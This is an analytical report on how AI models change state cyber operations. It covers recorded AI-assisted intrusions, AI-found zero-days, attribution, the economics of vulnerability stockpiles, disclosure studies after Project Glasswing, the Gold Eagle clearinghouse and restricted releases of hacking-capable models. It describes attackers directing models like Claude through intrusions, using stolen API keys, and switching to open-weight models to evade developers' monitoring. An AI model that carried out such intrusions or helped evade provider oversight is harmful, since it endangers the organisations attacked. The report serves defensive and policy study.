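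The term "fully automated" should be qualified, because Google placed the threat at a level where AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one person involved, according to Mancini (2026), in *Google*. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the attackers were exploiting unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, rather than using groundbreaking methods. Google also used the findings to promote its own AI security product in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

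### Which stages AI helps with

Google has reported on more countries than Anthropic has. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarises Google's findings on groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea. Together, the two companies have recorded state-linked groups using AI for tasks ranging from initial research on a target to sorting stolen files.

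| Stage | Recorded use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Studying targets | Iran's APT42 looked for email addresses and researched targets. China's Basin Castle profiled valuable targets. | SecurityWeek, on Google's findings |
| Deceiving people | APT42 translated material to make its messages convincing. GTG-20006 automated much of its phishing. | SecurityWeek; Anthropic |
| Preparing exploits | North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. | Google |
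| Hiding the source of an attack | China's APT27 developed software that probably manages a network of relay devices. | Google |
| Working inside a network | GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 collected passwords and moved between machines. | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Sorting stolen data | GTG-1002 ranked data by intelligence value. GTG-20006 organised hundreds of gigabytes. | Anthropic; Anthropic |

The evidence is broadest for the early stages of an operation, where several companies have seen hackers from different countries use AI for research and phishing. According to CSIS, Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails than on traditional ones. A convincing email can get a state into a network without a zero-day exploit.

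North Korean workers use AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and win remote jobs at Western technology companies. Coding assistants then help each worker hold three or four jobs at once. The jobs bring in money and can also give North Korea legitimate access to a company's systems without exploiting a software flaw.

There is less evidence of AI use inside networks that attackers have already entered, but it is more striking because that work used to take skilled people days. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3 percent of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used AI to write malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move through networks they had entered. These percentages measure how common each use was, not how much it helped. A group that automates a whole break-in counts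 as one account or a few, just like someone who asks for help with a short piece of code.

Assessments have also changed quickly. In the spring of 2026, CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and thought AI was mainly making familiar methods faster and cheaper. By September, models were directly carrying out or coordinating most of the operations Anthropic described. Most of those operations still relied on familiar methods, as CSIS had observed. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they do not show what a typical state operation looks like.

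### Zero-days found with AI

In its May 2026 report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes someone developed with AI. The criminals behind it were planning a mass attack, and Google did not link them to any state. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

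Google inferred that a model had found this flaw because the exploit's code had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at noticing and older search tools tend to miss. That makes its conclusion plausible. Google sells security services and uses AI to find flaws in software, so it benefits when customers take such threats seriously.

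The closest example to a state case is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its Chinese-speaking members, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. They found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in their own laboratory. A separate search of network devices produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but some may not be real because models often produce false alarms.

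Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not say that the Chinese state directed it, and the evidence for state direction is mixed. The group scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But when its members did the hacking themselves, they focused on victims inside China. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive cyber job at the Chinese security company QiAnXin.

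The students may have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building a reputation. Their motive matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because the government gets many of its exploits from private firms and could acquire the students' work later. Still, none of these cases shows that a state has used a zero-day that an AI model found.

The hackers in these cases were also using weaker models than Mythos. In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation. The recorded operations therefore give little idea of what an adversary could do with one of the strongest models.

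### What AI companies can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record every request, notice suspicious patterns, connect accounts that belong to the same group and ban them. Anthropic can do this for Claude and Google for Gemini, but neither can see what hackers ask the other's model. When a government runs an open-weight model on its own machines, not even the developer sees the requests.

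Google also gets evidence from its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for customers and can study malware and exploits even when the attackers never used Gemini. This sometimes reveals that they used an open-weight model. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* reports that Google found at least five families of malware using models such as Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Russia's APT28 and North Korea's UNC1069 were among the groups responsible. Malware that queries a model during an attack may contain evidence of which model it uses, but a hacker who uses a model only beforehand, to find a flaw or write the malware, may leave none.

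The public record therefore mostly covers hackers who used an American company's service and got caught. Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. Anthropic's September report covers activity only up to August 2026, three months before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A state that switched to Kimi in November could have run many operations since without appearing in any developer's records.

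The record also covers China and Russia more fully than the United States. American companies look for foreign hackers and publish what they find, but they have little reason to publish how American agencies use their models, and secrecy rules may forbid it. A count of published cases would therefore make China and Russia look like heavier users of AI than the United States, whether or not they are.

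### Who was behind an attack?

Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as the code they reuse, the mistakes they make in a foreign language and the hours they work. CSIS notes that AI weakens these clues by making different groups' code look alike, removing language errors and making working hours less regular. Skill used to be another clue, because only a well-funded team could attack many targets at once, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable. In a campaign against nine Mexican government agencies, one person using Claude Code and ChatGPT achieved results that would previously have suggested a team.

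An AI company can also misidentify its own users, because hackers steal the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI services and send requests under those customers' names. Anthropic found that one French-speaking activist had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

But hackers who use a hosted model also give its developer evidence that investigators rarely had before. Investigators can learn what an intruder did from the victim's records, and the intruder's requests to a model may reveal the purpose. Anthropic could see the Russian group's operational plans, and it learned that a member of the Changsha group was looking for a job. Similar records might settle what Volt Typhoon intends.

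Hackers can keep this evidence from investigators by switching to an open-weight model. Investigators would then have only the traces on the victim's computers, which AI has made harder to read. A state that runs its own model would therefore find it easier to deny an attack, and governments need to identify the attacker convincingly before they charge a foreign officer or impose sanctions.

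## Does AI make stockpiled vulnerabilities less valuable?

AI probably makes most vulnerabilities less valuable to keep secret, because software makers and rival intelligence services can find the same ones sooner. It also makes new vulnerabilities easier to find, so a government with a strong model may be able to replace the ones it loses. The best evidence comes from American companies that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese companies, but there was no clear change in how many of their flaws attackers used.

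### How long a secret lasts

A stockpiled vulnerability stays useful until someone else finds it or the software's maker removes it, sometimes by accident while rewriting the code. Suppose a government loses a constant fraction *r* of its vulnerabilities this way each year, and each one is equally likely to be lost. A vulnerability then lasts an average of 1/*r* years, and the fraction remaining after *t* years is (1 − *r*) to the power *t*. The table applies this to a government that starts with 100 vulnerabilities and adds none.

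| Yearly loss rate | Expected secret life | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16.7 years | 94 | 88 | 73 |
| 14.5% | 6.9 years | 86 | 73 | 46 |
| 50% | 2 years | 50 | 25 | 3 |

The two lower rates come from research done before AI models could find many flaws. The 50 percent rate is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of much faster rediscovery.

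### Loss rates before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, examined a private collection of zero-days. According to Federal Times, the collection held more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, and 40 percent of them were still unknown to the public. A flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders independently found about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile each year.

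These two results measure different things, although they seem to conflict because a yearly loss of 5.7 percent would imply an average life of more than 17 years. In a talk about the study, Ablon (2017) defined longevity as how long a flaw stays undiscovered and undisclosed to the public, and the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others discover and disclose in a given period. The length of that period can change the collision rate significantly, according to slides from a panel at the security conference Black Hat (2017).

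The 6.9-year life is probably the safer figure for a government to plan with, because a flaw loses its value however it becomes public. It means losing about 14.5 percent of the flaws each year. At that constant rate, a quarter would be gone within about two years and a quarter would still survive after about nine. This fits the old data fairly well. CFR's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* reports that about 25 percent of exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, and another 25 percent lasted more than nine and a half years.

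*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more rediscovery. It calculated that independent researchers had rediscovered 12.7 percent of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. The share was 10.8 percent for Chrome between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9 percent for Android in 2016 and 2017. These figures are from the October 2017 revision. The July version gave higher rates and contained two mistakes, which Herr and Schneier acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) before the revision.

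The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from people who wanted to keep them secret and had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Many of the flaws Herr and colleagues studied were in browsers and phones, where many researchers look for flaws to earn rewards. The 12.7 percent is also a share of all the flaws in the data, not a yearly rate, so it cannot replace *r* in the formula. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Once the maker has fixed a flaw, nobody has much reason to report it again, so later rediscoveries would not appear in the data.

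Neither study could observe a rival service finding the same flaw and keeping it secret, which is the event that matters most to a government. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection to RAND's data and also calls the sample small and possibly unusual. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put an exploit's average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. His estimate may be too low, since sellers profit when customers think they need new exploits often. Still, it implies a loss rate above 50 percent, so the rate assumed in the table would not have seemed absurd even in 2017.

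### Faster losses and cheaper replacements

A higher loss rate gives a government more reason to use a flaw now instead of saving it. If a military saves a flaw for a war that might start in five years, the flaw has a 73 percent chance of still being secret by then at a loss rate of 6 percent a year, but only a 3 percent chance at 50 percent a year. At the higher rate, the military would do better to break into the target now and stay there with stolen passwords, as Volt Typhoon has done in American infrastructure. Faster rediscovery could therefore lead to more break-ins in peacetime, because intruders can keep their access even after the flaw they used is fixed.

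Early disclosure, the alternative to early use, also becomes more attractive. The government gives up less by disclosing a flaw it would soon lose anyway, and its citizens gain more because a rival is more likely to know about the same flaw.

Cheaper discovery can offset faster losses. To keep 100 flaws in stock, a government has to replace six a year if it loses 6 percent annually, and 50 a year if it loses 50 percent. At $1 million each, the top of the range that a former White House official gave DeSombre Bernsen, the yearly cost rises from $6 million to $50 million. But if AI cuts the cost of a flaw below $120,000, replacing 50 a year costs less than replacing six did before.

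The full cost may not fall that far, because finding a flaw is only part of the work. RAND found that people needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw, and this work had become much slower by the time of DeSombre Bernsen's interviews. The browser tests showed that models can now do some of it, but attackers still need to check that an exploit works on the target's exact software version without leaving traces.

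Each flaw in a stockpile can therefore lose much of its value even if the stockpile stays the same size. The ability to find new flaws becomes more valuable. That ability requires a good model, enough computers to run many copies of it, and people who can turn its reports into reliable tools.

AI could also shrink the supply of exploitable flaws. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes this argument from Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography. When encryption keeps police and intelligence agencies out of a suspect's phone, they often turn to hacking, and the tools they buy need these flaws. If technology companies use AI to search their own products continuously, few may be left, even without better encryption. But companies also create flaws whenever they add code, so the supply shrinks only if they remove flaws faster than they add them.

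### Do similar models find the same flaws?

A rival's model threatens a stockpile only if it finds the same flaws. As a hypothetical example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 200 are easy for current models to find and 800 are hard. If a search has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5 percent chance of finding each hard one, it will find 180 easy flaws and 40 hard ones on average.

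A rival with a similar model then searches the same program. It also finds only 22 percent of all the flaws, but these include about 164 of the 220 that the first search found, or 75 percent. A government that refills its stockpile with a model would mostly be collecting flaws that other models can easily find. It would lose these cheap replacements soonest, while a hard-to-find flaw that a human expert found years ago might last much longer. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* made a similar distinction in 2017, comparing some vulnerabilities to bread, which goes stale, and others to salted herring, which keeps.

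The real overlap between the flaws that different models find is unknown, but Google's Big Sleep did rediscover a SQLite flaw that attackers already had, though with hints from analysts. Models are especially good at finding memory errors because a crash confirms the error with almost no effort, so different models should often find the same ones.

Mosk's November 2026 study of companies with access to Mythos Preview provides evidence on the other side. Outside researchers sent these companies roughly three times as many vulnerability reports after the companies got the model, even though the researchers did not have it. The companies' own searches had evidently missed some flaws. Most of the increase came from researchers who had no credited findings in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, but Mosk did not test whether different models find the same flaws.

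If some flaws are much easier to find than others, the loss rate will change over time. A new model may expose many flaws within months, leaving those it could not find. Suppose a stockpile of 100 flaws falls to 50 in the first year and then shrinks by 6 percent a year. After five years 39 are left, compared with three if half were lost every year. The next model could start the process again, so a government needs to know which of its flaws survived the last search.

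### Disclosures after Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk studied its twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, as well as IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using any of its models. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026.

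Mosk's method measures whether the gap between the two groups changed when the companies got access. It controls for lasting differences, such as the smaller size of the Chinese firms, but works only if disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. Mosk found no difference in trend between the groups before access, and no effect when he tested a false start date one year earlier. He also found no sign that Chinese disclosure rules had changed around the launch.

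Before they had access, the American companies disclosed an average of 29 flaws each per month. Their disclosures then rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more per company per month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even faster, so the increase was not just in trivial ones. Disclosures of flaws found by the companies' own staff rose from about four a month to 32. The companies also published flaws sooner after registering them, with a median of 22 days instead of 75, which suggests that the flaws were new discoveries rather than an old backlog.

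Mosk also compared the companies with nine Russian firms, but this adds little because those firms had only ten recorded flaws between them in the period. A comparison with 26 large companies outside China and Russia gives a much smaller increase, about 40 percent, and the estimate is less certain. That comparison has to stop in May, because some of those companies may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. It therefore misses the biggest increases, which came later. The evidence that there was an increase is stronger than the evidence for how large it was.

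### Did attackers lose their zero-days?

Mosk then checked the disclosed flaws against two catalogues of flaws that attackers have used. The probability that attackers were already using a flaw when the company disclosed it fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms and about 60 percent relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", because only thirteen companies had access.

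Mosk found no significant change in the number of zero-days, which was about four a month across the companies, so the result does not mean that zero-day attacks fell by 70 percent. The total number of disclosed flaws rose instead. Thirteen companies disclosing 29 flaws each make 377 a month, and four zero-days are about 1.1 percent of that. After a 120 percent increase, the total would be about 830, and four would be about 0.5 percent. Mosk concludes that the flaws the model added to the total were mainly ones that attackers were not using.

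The number of attacks may still fall. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before Mythos Preview was available. With so few cases, six months is also too short to detect even a large decline. Mosk's counts can rule out a doubling of attacks on the companies' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

The catalogues also record when somebody noticed an attack, not when it began, and some of the companies in the study are among those detecting the attacks. Only eight flaws in the Chinese firms' products led to a recorded attack within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 in the American companies' products, so one or two missed cases could affect the comparison.

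The biggest limit on studying stockpiles is that an unused flaw leaves no record. If Microsoft patches a flaw that the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security was saving, the agency loses it and nobody outside learns of the loss. Some of the extra flaws that the companies disclosed may have been in a government's stockpile. Mosk's results show that companies are removing more serious flaws, which makes such losses more likely, but they do not show how many losses have occurred.

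Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and the types of flaws they discover. This is compatible with Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change, since attackers can exploit the same number of flaws sooner. Mosk could not measure how quickly attackers exploited flaws, because only five of the relevant flaws were first attacked in the 90 days after disclosure.

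Mosk found that memory errors roughly doubled and that other flaws rose at least as much. Those other flaws included mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file. A government therefore cannot assume that a stockpile of subtle mistakes in program logic is safe.

### Software from excluded countries

Chinese and Russian companies could not use Mythos Preview, so their products did not get the extra search for flaws that American products got. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, although a private company imposed it. The restriction affects stockpiles unevenly. If a Chinese intelligence service saves flaws in Microsoft's products, Microsoft can look for them with one of the best search tools in the world. Chinese router makers had no access to that tool, so they were less likely to find the flaws that an American service had saved.

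The advantage has limits, because both countries use American software. If an American agency has a flaw that lets it read a Chinese official's iPhone, it loses that ability when Apple patches the flaw, just as a Chinese agency would. The advantage mainly applies to products that one country uses much more than the other.

It also leaves some people outside China less protected, because anyone who owns a Chinese router depends on its maker's ability to find flaws. The Chinese products with the most recorded flaws in Mosk's data were routers from Tenda and TOTOLINK. Attackers take over these routers in large numbers to build networks of infected devices, and can also use them to hide their location.

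Other researchers may reduce the gap. A researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other companies outside China. Reports on Chinese code also rose, but Mosk's data include few such cases. Chinese firms can now also use GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which were unavailable for most of the period he studied. If those models are as good at finding flaws as they are at breaking into test networks, Chinese software may get a similar search several months later.

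### Known flaws as a substitute

A government that loses a zero-day to a patch may still be able to use the flaw as an n-day. The patch helps attackers by showing them which code was wrong, as it did for the models in the browser tests. An intelligence service that can write an exploit before its target installs the patch briefly has something close to a zero-day.

A zero-day may remain useful for a while even after defenders catch it. Mosk cites research in which flaws stayed unpatched for a median of nine days, and an average of 34, after somebody detected an attack.

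CFR notes that experienced cyber commands and intelligence services mostly use known exploits anyway, as Salt Typhoon did. AI could make this easier by writing exploits for many more of the flaws that companies disclose. In Mosk's data, the number of these flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did, but recorded attacks did not rise with it. Attackers seem to have had more known flaws than time to use them. If AI agents can carry out more of each attack, a shortage of labour may no longer limit them.

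N-days are a poor substitute for zero-days when the target updates its systems quickly. Security companies can also program their products to detect attacks that use known flaws. A small water utility may leave a router unpatched for years, but a defence ministry is less likely to. Governments will probably keep paying for zero-days against their best-protected targets, while using n-days for much of their other work.

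### Companies as holders of unpatched flaws

Because of AI, organisations outside government now hold large collections of secret flaws. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that pace, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, though the two figures may not cover the same organisations.

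Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, security experts Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

ProPublica's Renee Dudley and Doris Burke reported on Microsoft's backlog of unpatched flaws in a story that Techdirt republished in August. According to slides from a mid-May meeting, Mythos Preview had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in April alone in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first, the important ones starting in August, and about 300 "moderate" ones after that. Across products such as Teams and Microsoft 365, the company had found hundreds of critical or important flaws, and most were still unpatched.

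A manager told the engineers to plan as if the rest of the world would catch up by May 31. The engineers assumed that adversaries with a similar model would then find the same bugs. The comparisons of American and Chinese models suggest that the date was too early, but the plan shows that people with access to the flaws expected rapid rediscovery.

The order in which Microsoft fixes flaws creates another risk. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four minor flaws combined can be as dangerous as one serious flaw. A model that is good at chaining flaws together could exploit those that a company has given the lowest priority. Microsoft said it had long considered chaining, among several factors, when assessing flaws.

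Mosk measured only flaws that somebody disclosed and fixed, so his finding that companies fixed flaws as quickly as before does not contradict the Microsoft documents. A company can fix those flaws quickly while other flaws wait in a private queue.

AI developers also have a backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, notes that Anthropic's public record of the flaws it had reported listed 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid bugs. She adds that Anthropic had not kept the record up to date, so the true number of patches may have been higher. OpenAI has said that it is reporting the zero-days connected with GPT-6 Astra to the maintainers of the affected software, but until a patch exists, both OpenAI and the maintainers hold the details.

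These companies intend to fix the flaws in their backlogs, not save them for operations as a government does with its stockpile. The difference hardly matters to a thief, except that a stolen backlog loses value as each patch comes out, which gives the thief a reason to use the flaws quickly.

### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes it as an attempt to centralise how organisations find and repair flaws. AI developers, security firms, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure can submit what they find. Gold Eagle is supposed to check the reports, remove duplicates, tell defenders which flaws to fix first and keep participants from searching the same code.

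The departments of Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense run it jointly, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. AEI, another think tank, says it is in the Treasury and builds on a coordination centre that Carnegie Mellon University has run since 1988. CISA still wants researchers to use its existing system for ordinary reports.

Companies take part voluntarily. FDD warns that they may hold back if sharing a flaw could expose them to lawsuits, antitrust claims or embarrassment, and it wants Congress to provide legal protection. But protection from lawsuits would also reduce companies' fear of liability, which is one reason they fix their products. Moussouris wants governments to consider more liability for commercial software makers, along with money for the volunteers who maintain open-source code.

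Moussouris mainly objects that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. People still have to confirm each report and write a patch, and Gold Eagle cannot do this for every company. It also cannot coordinate researchers who do not take part, or choose one order of repair that suits a hospital, a bank and a government agency equally. Three private projects started similar work within about a month of Gold Eagle's launch. Moussouris sells advice on handling vulnerabilities, but the backlogs at Microsoft and Anthropic support her point.

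In June, when an executive order called for the clearinghouse, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, argued that the order made it normal for AI companies to give the government advance notice of new models without giving defenders the same notice. It also noted that the order set no standard for disclosing flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) found that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That view seems fair, since removing thousands of duplicate reports would save maintainers time even if they still had to write every patch themselves.

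A collection of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. Moussouris argues that attackers have little reason to target a thousand organisations when one break-in could yield all their bugs. China's reporting system carries the same risk, though reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. But the Defense Department includes the NSA and Cyber Command, so a company that submits a flaw has to trust that the government will not use it before a patch exists. Without clear limits on such use, foreign companies in particular may prefer to report directly to the software's maker.

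### Should governments still keep flaws?

The US government's process for deciding whether to disclose or keep a flaw assumes that officials have time to discuss individual cases. *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) argues that this assumption is out of date and that AI-driven discovery requires the United States to change how it keeps vulnerabilities for offensive operations. It calls for moving beyond the existing process. Daniel was the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2014, when he said that a huge stockpile would leave Americans unprotected and would not serve national security.

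The numbers support replacing it. In one month, Mythos Preview found 231 serious flaws in SharePoint alone, nearly six times the number of vulnerabilities the government disclosed through the process in fiscal year 2023. The yearly review of flaws the government has kept would also come too late for many of them, because at a loss rate of 50 percent, half would be fixed or known to someone else by the first review.

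An agency could handle the volume by running several open-weight models on the same code, using its own computers, to see whether they find each flaw. If they did, rivals could probably find it too, and the agency could disclose it without a long debate. If they did not, officials could consider the case individually. The failed search would be some evidence for the NSA's belief that "nobody but us" can exploit the flaw, but it would not be proof, because a rival might have a better model or search for longer.

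Those who favour keeping flaws can point to RAND's finding that flaws have a long average life. Lawfare concluded that, if intelligence agencies had similar experience, prompt disclosure brought relatively little benefit. Herr drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own study, telling CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate meant keeping fewer flaws or examining them more strictly. Both positions depend on the rediscovery rate, and both are based on data from before AI models could search software on a large scale.

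A stronger argument for keeping flaws secret is that AI may reveal how many there are. If a product has hundreds of unknown flaws, disclosing one gives its users little extra protection, while the government loses a tool it may have spent months testing. An agency also cannot count on finding a replacement during a crisis, when it may need access within hours. The argument weakens if companies can remove most of the flaws that models find, because each disclosure then removes a larger share of those that remain.

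The case for secrecy is strongest for a tested exploit in a system that adversaries use, Americans rarely use and few outsiders search, such as specialised Russian military software. The case is much weaker for a flaw that a model easily found in Windows or a common phone. Many Americans depend on those products, and their makers are searching them with similar models, so a government that keeps the flaw secret may soon lose the use of it anyway.

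## How does the rivalry change what AI developers build and release?

The rivalry has changed what American developers release more than what they build. Anthropic and OpenAI would be training models to program better even if China had no AI industry, and models that get better at programming also get better at hacking. Both companies now give full access to their models' hacking abilities only to organisations they have approved. Leading Chinese developers still publish their best models for anyone to download, though Z.ai now gives security companies access first.

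### Can a developer leave the skill out?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview, reports that the model also had the highest scores so far on a variety of programming tests. A developer that refused to build a model that can hack would have to give up much of the model's programming ability, which customers pay for.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6-Cyber also suggests that the two abilities develop together. The company took its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it further to find zero-days and build exploit chains. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports mixed results. The specialised model was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits and at judging how serious new ones were. But it did worse on a test that also graded the quality of its reports, and on ExploitBench, the browser test, within the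 usual 300 turns. The general model probably had most of the skill before the specialised training.

Removing the skill afterwards is hard too. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities, yet the model matched Mythos 5 on the British cyber ranges. Anthropic instead leaves the skill in the weights and blocks its use. Its public model, Fable 5, is a version of Mythos 5 with a filter. A company manager explained in teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* that when a user asks for help finding vulnerabilities, Fable 5 refuses and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

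Still, developers don't have to train models specifically for hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for those tasks, but it could have stopped at Astra and still had a model that programs well.

### Staying ahead

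Anthropic argued in April that Mythos Preview was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. That is an argument for building stronger models sooner, but it is hard to attribute any particular decision to it, because American developers are closer behind one another than China is behind them. In April, Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed an estimate that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. On May 7, OpenAI began giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders, and a person familiar with the model said it was roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

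Competition for security customers probably explains the pace of new models better than competition with China does. Shao cites a forecast that companies would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and the company had just hired a chief revenue officer from the security software business.

At least one developer has delayed a model despite the race. In early August OpenAI delayed Astra after tests suggested that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes the delay as a slowdown in the model's development as well. OpenAI released Astra about a month later. Chinese models were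 at least four months behind, so the delay reduced OpenAI's lead over them only slightly.

### Arming defenders first

Project Glasswing is the clearest case of a company changing a release because of what attackers might do. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model off the market and gave it to eleven partners. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted the makers of the most widely used software to search their code for flaws first. Seven partners were technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two were security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), and the others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

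Anthropic gave participants free use of the model worth up to $100 million, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Participants who used up their free allowance would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The model had already found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

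Starting with these companies made sense because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer can install the fix. But *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that the programme appeared to omit Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make controllers for power stations and water works. Independent researchers got no access either, although Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024.

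On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company did not name the new members, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include makers of industrial controllers. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the new members came from countries friendly to the United States, such as France, India, Japan and South Korea. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

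In August Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without giving them its Mythos 5 model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background. A customer submits its own code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. The list is sensitive because it shows where the code is weak, but it covers only the code the customer submitted.

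Within a few months, Anthropic turned an emergency measure for some 50 organisations into a regular product. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Mythos 5.2, a later model for vetted organisations, costs $40 per million tokens written, about a third of the April price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### OpenAI's restricted models

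OpenAI started vetting security customers before Glasswing existed, publishing *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on February 5, two months before Anthropic's announcement. At first, Anthropic withheld a model that was more capable than any the public could use, while OpenAI mostly restricted who could use versions of its public models that refused fewer requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for a published flaw. Verified defenders got a version that would write one for use on their own test systems. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would also attack a live machine that the user named. OpenAI said it had not meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more skilled than the ordinary model.

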